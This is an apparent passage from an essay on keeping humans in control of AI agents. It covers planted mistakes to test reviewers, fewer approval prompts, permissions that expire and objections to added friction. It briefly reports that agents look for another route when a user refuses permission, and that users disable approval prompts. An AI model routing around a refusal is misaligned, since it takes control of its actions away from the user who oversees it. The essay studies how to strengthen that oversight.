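The example assumes that Ruth catches every mistake. If she catches only 60%, a clean run of 299 drafts shows only that the error rate is probably below 1.7%, and if she has stopped paying attention, the run is not evidence of a low error rate at all. To check how well she catches mistakes, the developer could occasionally slip in a draft with a deliberate mistake and hold it back if she approved it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes this to detect when a person's judgement is slipping.

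With one planted mistake a day, Ruth would see 20 in four working weeks. If she caught 12, her estimated catch rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. Twenty mistakes are enough to detect that she isn't reading at all, but not to detect a small decline. Anthropic used planted commands to measure its testers, but a one-off measurement can't show whether regular planted mistakes would keep people alert. They might, because people who know there is a mistake to find have a reason to look.

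The same paper suggests moving people between tasks before they tire, and having the AI's work reviewed by someone who doesn't benefit when it is approved. Ruth can't do the second on her own, because she benefits from every minute she saves, but a hospital or a tax office could.

### Fewer approvals

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for asking people to review fewer actions. Reviewers get tired, so a system that refers five actions a day to a person can be safer than one that refers five hundred. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the first system refers 70% of the dangerous actions and the reviewer stops 90% of those, or 63% of the total. The second refers all of them, but its reviewer is so tired that she stops only 10%. The paper's own results come from a model, not from tests on people.

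The experiment by Yan suggests that showing people fewer prompts isn't enough to make them block actions they didn't ask for. One group had to allow or refuse each of the simulated assistant's 18 actions. For another group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond what the user had asked for. This group still blocked only 53.9% of those seven, compared with 59.6% in the group that saw every action. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from fewer prompts over a long day. But an automatic check that refers a problem to a person still depends on that person's decision.

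A third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Their blocking rate across the seven actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on each action separately. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they usually said yes. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, which makes the comparison less certain. All three groups reported a high sense of control, so feeling in control is no better a guide to protection than satisfaction is.

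The content of prompts probably matters as well as their number. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 31 of its 290 reports of file damage to prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts make clear whether the user can recover from an action. A prompt for Ruth could read "This deletes 212 customer records and you can't get them back", rather than showing her a line of code.

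Amazon's platform for building agents also distinguishes between two kinds of approval, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda separate from Singapore's framework. In one, the user confirms an action. In the other, the agent hands the step back so the user can change the details or add information first. The second kind takes more effort but is harder to do by reflex.

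### Permissions that expire

Many OpenClaw users set the agent's permissions on the day they installed it, before they knew how well it worked. If those permissions expired after, say, 90 days, users would have to decide again after some experience using the agent. Some coding agents already offer permissions that last for one action or one session.

Renewal prompts could become one more thing that people click through. They would be more useful if they showed how often the agent had used each permission and what had gone wrong. Unused permissions could lapse without a prompt. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeatedly clicking "allow" shouldn't by itself count as a wish for the system to make the same decision in future, so an agent shouldn't turn past approvals into a permanent permission on its own. Researchers could test expiry by giving only half of an agent's new users permissions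 that lapse, then comparing how much access the agent still had in each group after a year.

### Buying on two scores

An employer could use satisfaction to help decide who gets a licence for a writing assistant, since people won't use a tool they hate, but use only tested error rates to decide what an agent may do without approval. The Department for Business and Trade collected both satisfaction data and measured results on Copilot, but it would need to test far more than 11 people to base permissions on those results.

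The two scores should also come from different people. If the team that championed an agent also designs its accuracy test, it may choose tasks it has already seen the agent do well. None of the evidence so far shows whether separate scores lead to better purchases.

### Objections

The most obvious objection is that these measures take time and work. People in Su's experiment spent nearly five minutes longer on their essays with the restricted chatbot, although they made up the time when they judged the passages. Someone also has to log mistakes, plant deliberate ones and maintain the tests. That may be worthwhile for an agent that pays invoices but not for one that suggests recipes, so not every measure should be applied to every tool.

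People also find ways around friction. Su and colleagues stopped participants from copying text between the study's page and other windows, so they couldn't easily use another chatbot. But Ruth could switch to a less demanding assistant in a minute, and many people have turned off Claude Code's prompts. Salerno and colleagues also point out that agents are designed to look for another route when a user refuses permission. A limit on what the agent can reach is therefore safer than a prompt that the user or the agent can get around.

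A third objection is that these rules and designs are paternalistic. If Ruth wants to trust her assistant with her own calendar and accept an occasional missed appointment, that is her business. This is a good argument against compulsory friction in personal tools. It is much weaker when the agent handles customers' addresses or patients' letters, because the customers and patients bear the risk and never agreed to it. Even for personal tools, it doesn't justify switching on broad access by default, since a user who never saw the setting didn't choose it.

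The last objection is that enjoyment may make people better supervisors. Someone who likes an agent will spend time with it, try things out and learn where it fails, while someone who finds it tedious may approve everything just to finish. There is some indirect support for this. The professional developers in Huang's study enjoyed working with agents and mostly reviewed every change. *Drag or Traction* (2026) studied designers using AI output that was designed to need further work. Some found the friction "liberating" and "like a game", while others found it only a drag.

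However, the developers were also experts whose jobs depended on good code, so their enjoyment may have had nothing to do with their care. Researchers could test the idea by having two groups review the same drafts, one as a plain list and the other as a game that awards points for each planted mistake found. If the game group still caught more real mistakes a month later, people who build AI assistants would have a reason to make checking enjoyable, not just the assistant itself.
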